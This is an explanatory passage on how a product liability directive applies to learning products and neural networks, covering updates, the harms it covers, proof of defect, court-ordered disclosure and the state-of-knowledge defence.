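For example, a robot lawnmower might learn the layout of a garden and gradually take corners faster. If the mower injures a child after a year, the manufacturer could try to show that it was safe when it left the factory. Showing this would probably not help if the manufacturer could still send the mower updates.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss, but only for individuals. It excludes property used solely for work and any data used for work. It would not have helped the companies in the Quoine case, whose losses were financial.

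An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. This can be very difficult if nobody can read the procedure that the product follows. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and, where proportionate, to present it in a form that is easy to understand. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the person has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can then try to prove the opposite.

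Manufacturers are still not liable if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defence could matter a great deal for neural networks, because a network's maker could argue that nobody can read its parameters well enough to find such a fault. An injured person could answer that better tests would have revealed the fault even if nobody could explain it, as searching backwards from near collisions revealed faults in the aircraft networks.
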